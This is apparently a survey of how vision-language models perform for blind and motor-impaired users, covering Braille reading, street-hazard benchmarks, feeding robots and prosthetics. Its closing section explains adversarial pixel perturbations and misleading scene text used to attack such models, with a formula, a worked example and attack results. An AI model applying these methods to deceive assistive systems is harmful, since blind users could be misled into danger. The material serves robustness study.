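The same team translated 500 questions that blind people had asked about their photos into 34 languages. PaliGemma scored highest of nine models in English, at 75.6%, but scored 16.9% across the other languages. Qwen2-VL did best across the other languages, scoring 44.9%, compared with 61.9% in English. The drop exaggerates how much worse the models interpreted the images, because PaliGemma and MiniCPM-V often understood a question but answered in English. Scores were similarly poor for widely used languages and for those with little training data.

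Karamolegkou and colleagues also tested captions on 324 photos of culturally specific items. One photo showed a 500-won coin from South Korea with a red-crowned crane on it. A model captioned it "an elegant coin featuring a bird in flight", which is true but doesn't help someone who wants to know what money they are holding.

The automatic score, RefCLIPScore, did not reflect this weakness. Qwen2-VL scored slightly higher on the culture-specific photos than on ordinary ones (76.9 against 75.9), yet when the researchers read 100 of its captions, 31% were accurate but generic. RefCLIPScore uses CLIP to measure how well a caption fits, so it may undervalue the same uncommon details that CLIP handles badly.

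### Braille

Results on Braille are available for 2026 models. People who read Braille can read a label by touch, so a photo reader mainly helps people who cannot, such as a teacher checking a pupil's work.

In the 2025 tests by Karamolegkou and colleagues, seven of eight open models could hardly read computer-drawn Braille. The researchers then trained one of them, Llama 3.2, on similar drawings. It scored up to 86.4 out of 100 on a measure of character overlap, and most of the improvement came within 30,000 examples. Both the training and the test used drawings, so the results suggest an easy fix for drawn Braille but don't show whether it would work on photographs of real Braille.

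*Learning to Read Braille* (Jangra, Gawane and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 259 photos of real Braille. Of these, 215 showed Grade 1, which spells words letter by letter, and 44 showed Grade 2, which adds contractions such as a lone "c" for "can". The table gives the share of photos that each system transcribed without error.

| System | Grade 1 | Grade 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.9% | 0% |
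| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 54.0% | 11.4% |
| Codex (GPT-5.6 Sol with software tools) | 62.8% | 0% |
| Claude Code (Opus 5.5 with software tools) | 88.4% | 40.9% |
| Qwen3.5-2B, trained on the 2025 drawings | 3.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B, trained on new synthetic images | 87.0% | 61.4% |

Claude Code could crop, enlarge and filter the photo before reading it. Both systems with tools took about three minutes and cost over 50 cents per image, which is impractical for reading a sign or a lift button.

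Many wrong answers were fluent. GPT-5.6 Sol transcribed eight unrelated photos as "hello world", and a user who can't read Braille has no way to spot such an error. GPT-6.1 Sol returned nothing for 30 of the Grade 1 photos and 22 of the Grade 2 photos, so the user would at least know that it had failed. *BrailleBench* (Zhang, Han et al., 2026) found that language models also did worse with typed Braille than with ordinary English, so part of the difficulty isn't visual.

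The two Qwen rows show how much the choice of training data matters. After training on the 2025 drawings, the model transcribed 96% of held-out drawings perfectly but only 3.3% of the Grade 1 photos. The new images varied the dots, spacing, paper, lighting and camera angle more realistically, and a quarter of the texts had scrambled letters so that the model had to read each character instead of guessing the word. Neither training set contained a real photo. Llama 3.2 improved in the same way, from one correct photo out of 259 to between 72% and 76%, so the gain is unlikely to be a quirk of Qwen.

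A few photos can noticeably shift the benchmark's Grade 2 scores, the Grade 1 texts average only 12 characters, and some models may have seen the photos during training, since many came from the internet. The researchers also looked at benchmark photos when deciding how to vary their synthetic images, which may have favoured their own models.

More synthetic data alone did not help. When Jangra and colleagues trained Qwen on 500,000 images with longer texts instead of 277,000 with short ones, its score on all the photos fell from 82.6% to 73.0%. Further training on 15,000 short texts, which are closer in length to the Braille in the photos, reversed most of the loss.

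## Obstacles, streets and moving cameras

A person walking towards a bollard has only a few seconds to avoid it, and the camera moves with every step, so there is less chance to retake a blurred photo than when identifying a tin in the kitchen. *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?* (Kim, An and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys in which about 40% of legally blind people had an accident or a fall at least once a month.

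A camera worn on the chest or in glasses swings with the wearer's stride, so the whole picture shifts even when nothing in the street moves. A model has to separate that shift from the movement of a cyclist. A kerb may also be in view for only a few frames before the camera tilts away.

An assistive system has to judge which objects are in the user's way as well as recognise them, because most things in a street obstruct nobody. Someone on the pavement needs to know about a bin ahead of them, but not a van parked across the road. If the answer takes five seconds, a user walking at one metre per second is already five metres past the place it describes. The wording also has to be usable. Six BLV participants in a pilot study by Kim and colleagues preferred directions and distances in metres or steps to general warnings to watch out for cars.

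### The objects that matter on a pavement

Training data are short of street objects that matter to blind people, just as they are short of Braille notetakers. In *A Dataset for Crucial Object Recognition in Blind and Low-Vision Individuals' Navigation*, Islam, Kabir and colleagues (2024) collected 21 online videos of blind and low-vision people finding their way on foot. They listed about 80 kinds of object that changed the person's course, gave useful feedback through the cane or could cause harm. A focus group of two blind people, two people with low vision and two sighted people familiar with non-visual navigation then revised the list to 90, with additions such as black ice and moving walkways.

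The list groups many objects by how well a white cane detects them. A cane will probably find a fire hydrant or rubbish bin but is less likely to find a barrier post or fold-out sign. An overhanging branch hits the face before the cane touches anything. Participants did not want an app to announce objects within reach of the cane, litter smaller than four inches, cars that stay on the road, or wet ground when it is raining.

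Most of the 90 objects are missing from common training sets, including ImageNet, MS-COCO and the street collections Cityscapes and Mapillary Vistas. The researchers singled out nine objects as especially important, but only three appeared in any of the sets compared. They then tested seven models on still frames from the videos. In the table, precision is the share of reported objects that were in the frame, and recall is the share of objects in the frame that the model reported.

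| Model | Objects it could report, out of 90 | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YOLOv7 | 12 | 94.4% | 15.7% |
| Mask R-CNN | 12 | 60.8% | 18.0% |
| Faster R-CNN | 12 | 60.3% | 18.4% |
| HRNet V2 | 15 | 61.1% | 40.0% |
| RAM | 54 | 81.8% | 27.2% |
| GPV-1 | 90 | 22.7% | 80.7% |
| BLIP | 90 | 33.7% | 82.6% |

YOLOv7's detections were nearly always right, but it had no label for 78 of the 90 objects. BLIP and GPV-1, two early models that answer questions about images, could report all 90 because the researchers asked them a yes-or-no question about each one. Two thirds of BLIP's "yes" answers were wrong, and each would have told a walker about an object that wasn't there.

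All seven models are old, and a current VLM can probably name most of the 90 objects. The tendency to say "yes" too readily may be harder to fix. The labels record only whether an object is somewhere in the frame, so a model could score perfectly and still announce every visible car, whether or not it is in the user's way.

### One scene, a hundred answers

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Use of VLMs for Navigation Assistance for People with Blindness and Low Vision*, tested whether models give the same answer each time they are shown the same scene. They took 150 photos of indoor and outdoor scenes with chairs, benches and sofas. They kept the camera fixed so they could change one thing at a time, such as the number of chairs or the position of an obstacle. They then ran 34 combinations of scene and prompt from this set 100 times each. The six models included GPT-4o, Gemini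 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all of which now have successors.

GPT-4o counted one, two or three chairs correctly every time, and its accuracy stayed above 77% with up to six. Gemini 1.5 Pro was right in only 7% of its attempts at one scene with three chairs and 14% at another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet counted evenly spaced groups of four and six chairs correctly 100 times out of 100, but it miscounted unevenly placed groups of three and five every time. GPT-4o was also nearly always right about which of two chairs was closer, while other models' accuracy depended on where the chairs stood.

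A user who doubts an answer might ask again, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have repeated the same wrong count, which the user could easily take as confirmation. The counting test had only eight scenes, so it is better evidence of consistency than of how often a model would miscount in everyday use. The camera was also fixed, so the test left out the sway that makes video from a walking user hard to interpret.

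### Warnings that nobody asked for

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VIABench*, tested models on moving footage. Their benchmark has 761 first-person videos, 46.9 hours in total, with 14,526 annotations. Visually impaired people filmed or shared 530 of the videos, about 44 hours, on YouTube, Bilibili and Douyin. EgoBlind, an earlier set of videos by blind people, tests only answers to questions. VIABench has three tasks:

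- **Proactive reminder:** the model watches the video and must speak up, unasked, about 21 kinds of event, such as an obstacle, a flight of stairs or a drift off the crossing.
- **Question answering:** the model answers a question using only the video up to that moment.
- **Vision-guided interaction:** the model gives instructions step by step until the user has completed a task, such as finding an object.

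Annotators marked the period in which each warning would be useful. For an obstacle, this period starts when a blind walker should first hear about it and ends when the walker can no longer avoid it or it has gone. Annotators mostly considered a zone reaching 1.5 to 2 metres ahead and 50 centimetres to each side, but they included more distant things whose path would cross the walker's. They had to ignore sound and could not use later frames to decide what the walker needed to know.

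### Turning a model into an alarm

Most VLMs respond only when prompted. Asking the model the same question every second can produce warnings, but requires running it again for each frame. VIABench uses a method that needs less computation for open models, giving them a fixed question, "Should the user be warned? (A) Yes; (B) No", followed by all the frames in order.

These models process their input as a sequence in which each position can draw only on earlier ones. At the end of frame *k*, the model's internal state therefore reflects the question and every frame so far, but nothing later. The model's output layer converts that state into a score for every word-piece it could write next. The method keeps only *a*ₖ, the score for "A", and *b*ₖ, the score for "B":

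P(warn at frame *k*) = e^*a*ₖ / (e^*a*ₖ + e^*b*ₖ)

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 for "A" gives 88%. When a frame triggers the alarm, the model writes the warning in a second step.

On a 53-second clip with six events, this method detected the events as well as a separate query each second did, and took 76.9 seconds instead of 344.6. That is still longer than the clip. The method also reads an answer partway through the input, whereas models learn to answer after all of it, so the alarm scores might underestimate how well some models judge the scene.

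Generating the warning also takes time. With 32 frames of input on one Nvidia L20 graphics processor, Qwen2.5-VL-7B needed about 4.6 seconds per response and InternVL3.5 about 15.5 seconds. Someone walking at one metre per second would cross the two-metre warning zone in two seconds, before either model finished its response.

### What the models scored

A warning scores 0 if it comes outside the marked period. Otherwise, GPT-5 compares it with the annotator's version and scores it from 0 to 1. The result reported here is the average across all events, including missed ones, on a scale of 0 to 100. GPT-5 grades the other two tasks in a similar way.

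| Model | Overall | Unprompted warnings | Obstacles | Covered camera | Abnormal view | Questions | Guided interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 28.8 | 21.9 | 18.9 | 25.7 | 42.9 | 62.9 | 51.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.1 | 21.3 | 16.6 | 27.1 | 63.6 | 58.8 | 43.5 |
| GPT-4o | 25.2 | 19.2 | 16.6 | 24.3 | 52.1 | 56.6 | 43.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 19.1 | 18.5 | 13.5 | 26.4 | 49.7 | 39.5 | 20.1 |
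| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 13.6 | 11.8 | 9.7 | 18.9 | 12.9 | 38.9 | 27.1 |
| LiveCC | 6.7 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 5.1 | 37.1 | 22.0 |

GPT-5 had the best overall score, which is much closer to its result for warnings than to the other two, presumably because most of the annotations are warnings. The gap between 62.9 for questions and 18.9 for obstacles matters most for a walker, who can't ask about a pole they don't know is there.

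InternVL3.5-8B's results help separate bad timing from bad content. Its alarm went off within 43.0% of the marked periods. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues gave it the 32 frames just before the right moment, and its warnings scored 43.9. Multiplying the two gives about 19, close to its actual score of 18.5. So it lost more than half of the available credit through bad timing, and more than half of the rest through bad content.

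Two of the 21 kinds of event concern the camera itself, and both call for an immediate warning. "Camera obstruction" means something partly blocks the lens, and the model should tell the user to adjust it. "Camera content anomaly" covers an abnormal view, such as a camera pointing at the sky or an overexposed picture.

No model scored above 28.9 when the camera was covered. InternVL3.5-8B triggered an alarm in 68.2% of those periods, compared with 37.0% for obstacles, so its low final score of 26.4 mostly reflects the content of its warnings. A useful warning has to mention the blockage and perhaps which side it is on, so that the user knows which hand to move.

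Drifting off course was among the hardest events. GPT-5 scored 16.0 on it, and no open model scored above 4.8. Increasing the input from 8 frames to 128 changed the scores of the four open models tested by only a few points, perhaps because footage of the pavement from a minute ago is no longer relevant.

Some models also failed to correct mistaken assumptions in users' questions. In one video, a user standing on fixed stairs between two escalators asked why the escalator wasn't moving. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that these were stairs, but InternVL3.5-8B suggested a malfunction, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered that the escalator might be out of service.

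### How far to trust the VIABench scores

The scoring does not directly penalize false alarms. LiveCC, a model built for live commentary, spoke during 75.8% of the marked periods because it described the scene almost continuously. Its irrelevant content kept its warning score down to 3.1, but it lost no points for the constant talk itself. The focus group of Islam and colleagues wanted silence about anything the cane could handle, which makes sense for people who rely on hearing traffic.

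Sighted annotators staged the other 231 videos because public footage of guided interaction is scarce. These videos affect only the interaction task, so the warning and question scores use footage from visually impaired people. That footage is still selective, because it comes from people who publish videos and the researchers screened it for quality.

GPT-5 graded the answers and was also one of the models tested. A language model may give higher grades to wording like its own, and GPT-5 leads Gemini 2.5 Pro by only 0.6 points on unprompted warnings, so their order on that task means little. This bias is unlikely to explain GPT-5's low score, since it would raise that score.

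The researchers also tested open and closed models differently. Closed models don't expose the internal scores that the alarm method needs, so the researchers sent them one frame per second, each without the earlier frames. A single frame can't show that a walker is drifting or that a cyclist is getting closer. The closed models' warning scores therefore probably understate what they could do with video, and the comparison with open models is rough.

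### Telling which objects are in the way

*EGOPASS-BENCH* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark focused on the walker's path, tests newer models than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which have since been replaced. The team used Ray-Ban Meta glasses to film everyday walks at junctions and in shopping streets, parks and residential areas, and wrote 2,201 questions about 284 clips, most only two or three seconds long.

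An object counts as relevant if it could collide with the wearer or leave too little room within two seconds, or if the wearer must start to adjust within that time. Some questions ask whether a named object is moving, or whether it needs more or less attention at the end of the clip than at the start. Others give no hint, and the model must list every relevant object itself. The score for such a list is

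score = max{0, (correct objects − extra objects) / relevant objects}

If two objects are relevant and a model lists one of them and a harmless parked car, it scores (1 − 1) / 2 = 0. If nothing is relevant, an empty list scores 1 and any other list scores 0. Unlike VIABench, this test penalizes false alarms heavily.

| Respondent | Is the object moving? | How does it affect passage? | Find the relevant objects |
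| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People (mean of two) | 94.1% | 79.9% | 79.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.3% | 49.5% | 55.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.3% | 48.0% | 52.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.6% | 46.8% | 44.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73.9% | 32.6% | 39.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol without images | 78.4% | 37.5% | not tested |
| An empty list every time | not applicable | not applicable | 36.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol answered 78.4% of the motion questions correctly without the images. It could evidently guess many answers from the wording (a lamp post, for example, is unlikely to be moving), so the high motion scores are less impressive than they look. The passage questions are harder to guess, but images raised the model's score on them by only about nine points.

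GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score of the 14 configurations tested. On 394 pairs of questions about the same objects, it judged the motion correctly in 91.4% of cases and the change in passage in 66.5%. It often treated objects that came closer as more in the way. In one clip, a pedestrian approaches but steps aside, which opens a path for the wearer. Six of the eight models that received still frames rated the pedestrian as now needing more attention. Astra made this kind of error on 112 of the 181 questions where the need for attention had fallen.

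When Astra had to find the objects itself, it named 278 or 279 of the 431 relevant ones (one description was ambiguous) and about 225 irrelevant ones. It raised a false alarm in about 30% of the 211 questions where nothing was in the way. A walker warned about every object it named would get about four unnecessary warnings for every five useful ones.

All 14 configurations did worse when fixtures or vegetation narrowed the wearer's path than when someone or something crossed it. Astra, for example, scored only about 30% on narrowed paths, compared with 60.5% on crossings. This is a problem for blind walkers, because a hedge or a post makes no sound.

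Conditions on a blind person's walk would probably be harder. The wearers were evidently sighted, since they proposed the reference answers partly from the footage. The researchers also discarded and re-shot recordings in which key objects were hard to see. The two-second limit draws on the time drivers take to brake for something they can see, but a blind walker first has to listen to the warning, and an eight-word warning takes nearly three seconds at an ordinary speaking pace.

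### Light, weather and place

Suppose a head-worn camera captures a 90-degree view in an image 448 pixels wide. A pole five centimetres thick and two metres away is about six pixels wide in the image. If the wearer's head turns at 60 degrees per second and the shutter is open for a fiftieth of a second, the pole smears across about five pixels, and a model may still detect it. At night the shutter might stay open for a tenth of a second. The smear then grows to about 23 pixels, four times the pole's width, and the pole fades into the background.

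Wet tarmac reflects lamps and signals, so a light can appear twice, and the glare may hide a crossing's painted markings. A glass door is hard to detect because the image shows the room behind it, which looks like open space. Only the frame, the handle or a faint reflection reveals the door. A model can also fail in a new city, even in perfect light, if the crossings, kerbs or tactile paving look unlike those in its training images.

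To measure such a shift, researchers need scores for the same task in both conditions, ideally on the same route. Liu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues report their main results by task or type of event, and Islam and colleagues pool all their frames. These benchmarks therefore don't measure how many points a model loses between day and night, dry and wet ground, or one city and another. They also don't isolate glass doors or thin poles.

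VIABench comes closest to testing the effects of weather, with a category for uneven, slippery or obstructed ground. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.5 in this category and GPT-5 scored 42.5, while GPT-4o and the best open model both scored 15.0. These scores measure how well models warn about a bad surface, but not whether a wet surface makes them miss a kerb.

Driving datasets are a weak substitute for footage from a walker's camera, even though they contain plenty of street scenes. A car's camera sits on a rigid mount behind headlights and looks along the road, while a walker's camera sways above the pavement. Islam and colleagues also point out that KITTI-15, a dataset common in self-driving research, has no labels for dropped kerbs, ramps or crossings. A drop in performance measured on driving data at night would not show how often a walking aid fails to detect a step.

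Some hazards may be impossible for any camera to detect. Everyone in the focus group wanted warnings about ice, but two doubted that an AI could detect it when people with perfect eyesight struggle to. One suggested that the app could combine camera images of the street with local weather data and warn the user when the temperature approaches freezing.

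## Feeding robots, powered limbs and wheelchairs

Feeding robots, prosthetic hands and powered legs turn the output of a vision model into movement. If the model misjudges a slice of banana, the slice slides off the fork. If it selects the wrong grasp type, the hand closes badly around a mug. If it mistakes a staircase for level ground, the leg assists with the wrong kind of step.

Most users of these devices can see, so they often notice an error that a blind person would have no way to check. But a person with quadriplegia who sees a fork heading for their eye can't push the robot's arm away. Contact also gives these devices feedback that a phone app lacks, so an empty fork is obvious at once, whereas an app's mistaking a tin of pears for peaches can go unnoticed.

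The device can also block its own camera. The fork that a robot is aiming may obstruct the view from a camera on its wrist, and a camera in a prosthetic palm loses sight of the object as the fingers close. Vision is therefore useful mainly before contact.

### Picking up a bite

A feeding robot has to find a piece of food and decide where and at what angle to insert the fork. In *Robot-Assisted Feeding* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2019), a detector called RetinaNet first draws a box around each piece. Depth measurements then show whether the piece lies alone, against the rim or another piece, or on top of other food. A small convolutional network, SPANet, uses the cropped image and this information to mark the long axis of the piece and predict the success rate of six actions (three fork tilts, each with the tines along or across the food). The robot then attempts the piece and action with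 the highest predicted rate.

SPANet does not need to identify the food, which should help with unfamiliar foods, because a stick of celery and a strip of bell pepper respond to a fork in much the same way. Its training data came from 2,450 attempts on 16 fruits and vegetables.

When the researchers left a food out of training, the expected success rate of SPANet's chosen action fell by 18% on average. Seven of the 16 foods showed little loss. For banana and kiwi, its choice was no better than random, probably because a picture doesn't show how slippery a piece is. The researchers calculated these rates from recorded attempts in which a person had placed the food directly under the fork, so the rates exclude errors in finding the food.

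Tests on full plates did include the camera. The robot had to pick pieces off a bed of lettuce, where they often lay close together. On two plates with three foods that SPANet had not been trained on, 91% of attempts succeeded. On a plate of foods it had been trained on, 83% did, perhaps because strawberry, honeydew and broccoli are harder to skewer. These rates exclude five failures to plan a movement. They also exclude two pieces of honeydew and one of broccoli that RetinaNet could not detect correctly against the green lettuce, though a person being fed would count those as failures.

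The vision system sometimes gave partly hidden pieces the wrong bounding box or axis, but the researchers did not pile the target foods on one another, so the test provides little evidence about food buried under other food. Neighbouring pieces can also make food easier to pick up, since a tilted fork picked up banana slices far more often when they rested against something that could stop them sliding.

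### Learning an unfamiliar food

Gordon, Meng and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Robot-Assisted Feeding*, found that training SPANet on more foods and more attempts barely improved its results on unseen foods, and made them worse for banana. They instead had the robot learn from its own failures, keeping SPANet's image features fixed and updating only the last layer after each attempt.

The robot learns only whether the action it tried worked, so it has to try others now and then. One of the algorithms they tested, LinUCB, gives each action *a* the score

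score(*a*) = *θ*ₐ · *x* + *α* × √(*x*ᵀ *A*ₐ⁻¹ *x*)

where *x* is the list of image features and *θ*ₐ holds the learned weights for that action. The first term is the predicted success. *A*ₐ accumulates the features of foods on which the robot has already tried the action, so the second term is large when it has little experience of that action on similar food. The constant *α* sets the weight of this bonus. After a few banana slices slip off a vertical fork, the score for that action drops, and a tilted action that the robot has hardly tried can overtake it.

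In 60 attempts that cycled through apple, banana and grape, every algorithm settled on the best actions within about 10 failures per new food. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too many for one meal, but point out that the robot has to go through them only once. They discarded attempts in which fewer than two of the fork's four tines touched the food because of a perception or planning error. The method can therefore correct a bad choice of angle, but the experiment did not test whether it can compensate for vision errors that send the fork to the wrong spot.

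### What touch adds

A force sensor on the fork can detect some properties of food that an image doesn't show. In *SAVOR* (2025), GPT-4V estimates a food's softness, moisture and viscosity from an image. If the robot's first attempt to pick up the food fails, another network revises the estimate using the video and forces recorded during that attempt. The researchers tested the system on ten dishes, with up to three attempts at each piece.

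| Sensing | Attempts that succeeded | Pieces picked up within three attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vision only | 27.1% | 65.8% |
| Touch only | 40.1% | 77.2% |
| Vision and touch | 51.5% | 87.3% |

The vision-only version often mistook carrots for softer food because their colour was similar to that of the strawberries and watermelon on the same plate. Touch can rule out that mistake. The touch-only version confused tofu with nuts, which vision can tell apart. A fork that goes straight through tofu hits the plate, and the sudden rise in force resembles the resistance of a nut.

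The 27.1% figure probably understates what a camera can contribute. A competing method, which had a VLM judge a photo taken after the fork touched the food, succeeded in 43.8% of attempts without force data. In separate tests on 20 single foods, *SAVOR* did about as well on the ten unseen foods as on the ten familiar ones.

### Meals outside the laboratory

These results come from robots that did not feed anyone. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) describes most feeding research as laboratory work and discusses two systems that researchers took into homes. These tests don't apply to Obi and Neater Eater, the two commercial feeding robots still on sale in 2025, because both use fixed movements and don't detect food or faces.

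*Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) describes the first of the two home-tested systems. The system leaves much of the detection to the user, who taps a piece of food in the live camera view. Segment Anything, a general segmentation model, generates three possible outlines around that point, and the user picks one. The robot then chooses an action with the learning method from the 2019 work.

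Six people with motor impairments each used a feeding robot to eat a meal of their choice in an office, conference room or cafeteria. The robot picked up food in 65% to 88% of attempts, depending on the person and the meal, and in 137 of 182 attempts (75%) overall. The University of Washington's *assistive feeding robot gets tested outside the lab* (2025) reports around 80% success on entrées, a rate that users in an earlier study had considered good enough. The 75% figure includes missed aims, which the earlier studies excluded, so it is not evidence that the robot skewered food less well than in 2019.

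Getting the food to the mouth went better. For one participant, the robot stopped where they could eat the bite 94% of the time, and for the others it did so every time. Researchers still had to step in 24 times over the six meals, for instance to move a plate or restart software. A typical bite took one to nearly two and a half minutes, compared with 18 to 30 seconds for people without disabilities.

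Jonathan Ko, one of the six and a co-author, then used the robot at home for five days. Lighting was the main problem for the camera. Windows, lamps and shiny surfaces produced backlight and shadows, and the face detector sometimes responded to reflections on his forehead. A caregiver put a cap on him, which helped. At other times the detector was so unreliable that he didn't want the robot to approach his face on its own. He reset its waiting position so that turning a single joint would bring the fork to his mouth, and controlled that movement himself with one button.

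The camera mount had also been damaged in transit. Nanavati and colleagues calculate that an error of 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) in the camera's angle could put the fork 5 millimetres off centre when the plate's distance changed by 10 centimetres. That is enough to make a piece of food roll away.

Ko ate all ten meals with the robot, but it picked up at least 80% of bites without his direct control in only five of them, and brought at least 80% to his mouth without it in six. An evaluation would need to count both finished meals and autonomous bites to show that he could eat with the robot and how often he had to take over. An occupational therapist judged that he had gone from fully dependent at meals to needing someone on standby.

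As another safeguard, the software stopped the arm if it met more than 1 newton of resistance near the face, roughly the weight of a small apple. A force sensor reacts only after contact, so it can't prevent the fork from touching an eye, but Ko could stop the arm before contact.

### Finding the mouth

*FEAST* (Jenamani, Silver and colleagues, 2025) added checks before contact. The software defines a zone where each user's head should be, based on how far that person can move. If the camera detects a head outside the zone, such as a caregiver's face behind the user, the robot goes into a safe state.

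By default, the robot measures the head's position once and stops at a set distance outside the mouth, so the user has to lean forward. If the user turns away afterward, the fork may arrive in the wrong place. People who can't lean forward can choose a mode that tracks the head continuously and puts the food inside the mouth. In that mode, the arm yields when something pushes against it. The fork holder also has a weak point that snaps under excessive force, leaving only the fork tip in the person's mouth.

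A robot can track the mouth correctly and still misread why it is open. One of the two people who tested the system found that talking would trigger the usual open-mouth signal. He could define a different signal that required holding his mouth open for longer.

Both testers were co-authors, and each ate three meals at home in January 2025 with few interventions by the researchers. Users could also correct the vision system by selecting a different bite or marking on the camera image exactly where the fork should go. Six meals with two people are enough to show that such a system is workable, but too few to give a reliable failure rate.

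### Stairs and powered legs

A powered leg or exoskeleton uses different control settings for level ground and stairs, and has to switch between them at the right step. A camera can detect a staircase before the foot reaches it, but stairs vary in shape, material and style. *StairNet* (2023), which describes a project to develop stair-recognition models for these devices, warns that misclassifying a staircase could cause a severe fall.

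*Environment-based Assistance Modulation for a Hip Exosuit via Computer Vision* (2022) shows why average accuracy can mislead. The exosuit, a soft wearable device that assists the hips, uses a convolutional network to distinguish level ground, stairs going up and stairs going down. When participants walked a route that included all three, accuracy was above 85% for each class but fell below 80% over the steps just before and after a change of terrain, where the device had to change its behaviour. At that point the image probably contains both floor and stairs, and the right answer depends on where the next foot will land.

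A separate part of the controller estimates the phase of the wearer's stride, which can help time the assistance even when the image is poor but presumably can't detect an approaching staircase. The terrain scores don't measure how well the classifier would work with a new wearer, an unfamiliar building, dim light or a camera that has slipped. Testing that would require excluding all images of some staircases and some people from the training data. It would also require recording mistimed assistance and stumbles, since a wrong label for a single frame may never affect the leg.

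### Choosing a grip

Most powered prosthetic hands respond to electrical signals from muscles in the remaining arm. A camera can add information about an object so that the hand forms a suitable shape before reaching the object.

The camera's position affects which grasp looks right. A bottle lying on a table looks long to the user, but a palm camera approaching from one end may capture only its round base. Han, Bonato and colleagues (2021), in *From Hand-Perspective Visual Information to Grasp Type Probabilities*, therefore trained on images from the hand's viewpoint but used grasp labels that people had chosen from the eye's viewpoint. *HANDS* (2021) argues for the same pairing. An earlier team had trained a network on eye-view images and then run it on a palm camera, which creates a distribution shift even in the laboratory.

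Recognising an object correctly may not be enough to determine the right grip. *Grasp Pre-shape Selection by Synthetic Training* (2022) tested this for the Hannes prosthetic hand by assuming perfect object recognition and giving each object its most common grasp. This was right 100% of the time for objects with only one suitable grasp, but only 56% of the time for objects with several. A mug, for example, might need one grip at the handle and another at the rim.

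A camera on the hand helped with these objects. Between 0.7 and 1.7 seconds into the recording, it distinguished the possible grips better than a camera at the wearer's viewpoint, probably because the part the person was reaching for had begun to fill the frame. The narrower view might also help to pick out one object among several, but this comparison covered only different grips on the same object.

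The best mounting position also depends on the object's shape. In the simulations of *Vision-Guided Grasp Planning for Prosthetic Hands in Unstructured Environments* (2025), a camera in front of the palm gave the best results for a cylinder. For a rectangular block, a camera beside the wrist did better because less of the block's flat faces was hidden. A camera above the hand ranked between the two, with 83.3% of grasps successful. No one wore the hand, so these results don't account for arm fatigue, a sleeve covering the lens or a user changing their mind mid-grasp.

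Han and colleagues describe cameras as a way to replace or complement signals from the body. If the vision system fails and the hand forms the wrong shape, a wearer whose muscles still control when it closes can see the mistake and hold back. A system that closes the hand based on the camera alone removes that check.

### Doorways and wheelchairs

*Cheap or Robust?* (2017) reports that two earlier camera-based methods for helping powered wheelchairs find doorways or free space were not robust to poor lighting or visual clutter. This is a judgement about those systems, not a measured loss of accuracy. One method looked for door-shaped outlines, which a bookcase or picture frame could also produce.

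Laser scanners don't depend on room lighting, but 2D scanners measure distance in only one horizontal plane. One mounted near the floor can detect an open doorway and miss a shelf at chest height. Neither a door-shaped outline nor a single laser plane can rule out such a shelf, but depth measurements over the full height of the opening could reveal it.

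## Adversarial perturbations and misleading text in the scene

An adversarial perturbation is deliberately designed to make a model fail, unlike blur or a stray thumb in the frame. A change too small to see can therefore disrupt recognition more than a bad smear, and so can a single written word in the scene.

### What an attacker can change and know

An attacker who can alter the pixels of a digital image has the most control. To alter a cook's photo of a tin, the attacker would have to break into the phone, the app or the connection to the server. It would be easier to send the user a picture, or post one online, that was altered before it reached a description tool.

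Someone who can only put a sticker on an object has less control, because distance, angle and lighting change how the sticker looks in the photo. A printed sign or handwritten note takes no technical skill, and it works because models can read text in images.

Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. In a white-box attack, they have the model's weights and can calculate how each pixel affects the output. In a black-box attack, they work only from the model's answers, or they prepare the attack on another model and hope it also works on the target. Most pixel tests assume a white-box attacker because that gives the worst case, but outsiders don't have the weights of the proprietary models behind tools such as Be My AI.

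An attacker rarely knows what the user will ask. *Devil in the Lens* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker knows only the type of scene, such as a staircase or an exit, and writes text to suit the questions people are likely to ask there.

### How a tiny change can reverse an answer

The standard formula for a small perturbation is

*δ*\* = arg max *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*), with |*δ*ᵢ| ≤ *ε* for every *i*

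Here *x* is the image as a list of colour values, *f* is the model and *y* is the right answer. The loss *L* grows as the model's output moves away from *y*. The change *δ* is the one that increases *L* the most without moving any colour value by more than *ε*. Colour values usually run from 0 to 255, so an *ε* of 8/255 lets each value move by up to eight steps, or about 3% of the range.

Suppose a simple model multiplies each of 100,000 colour values by a weight of +0.001 or −0.001 and adds up the results. A positive total means "sardines" and a negative one means "beans". A photo of sardines scores +40. An attacker moves every value by one step, down where the weight is positive and up where it is negative. Each move lowers the total by only 0.001, but together they lower it by 100, to −60, and the model outputs "beans".

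If the same one-step changes went in random directions, they would mostly cancel out and typically shift the total by about 0.3. This is why a model that copes well with camera noise can still fail under attack. Real networks are roughly linear only over small changes, so attack programs repeat steps of this kind.

### Pixel attacks on blind people's questions

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, attacked 500 VizWiz images. The attacker had full access to the model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open VLM that normally uses a CLIP image encoder. FARE and Sim-CLIP are versions of CLIP with extra training on attacked images. The table gives accuracy on the questions about these images.

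| Image encoder | No attack | Up to 4 steps | Up to 8 steps | Up to 8 steps, stronger attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard CLIP | 43.6% | 9.8% | 8.9% | 0% |
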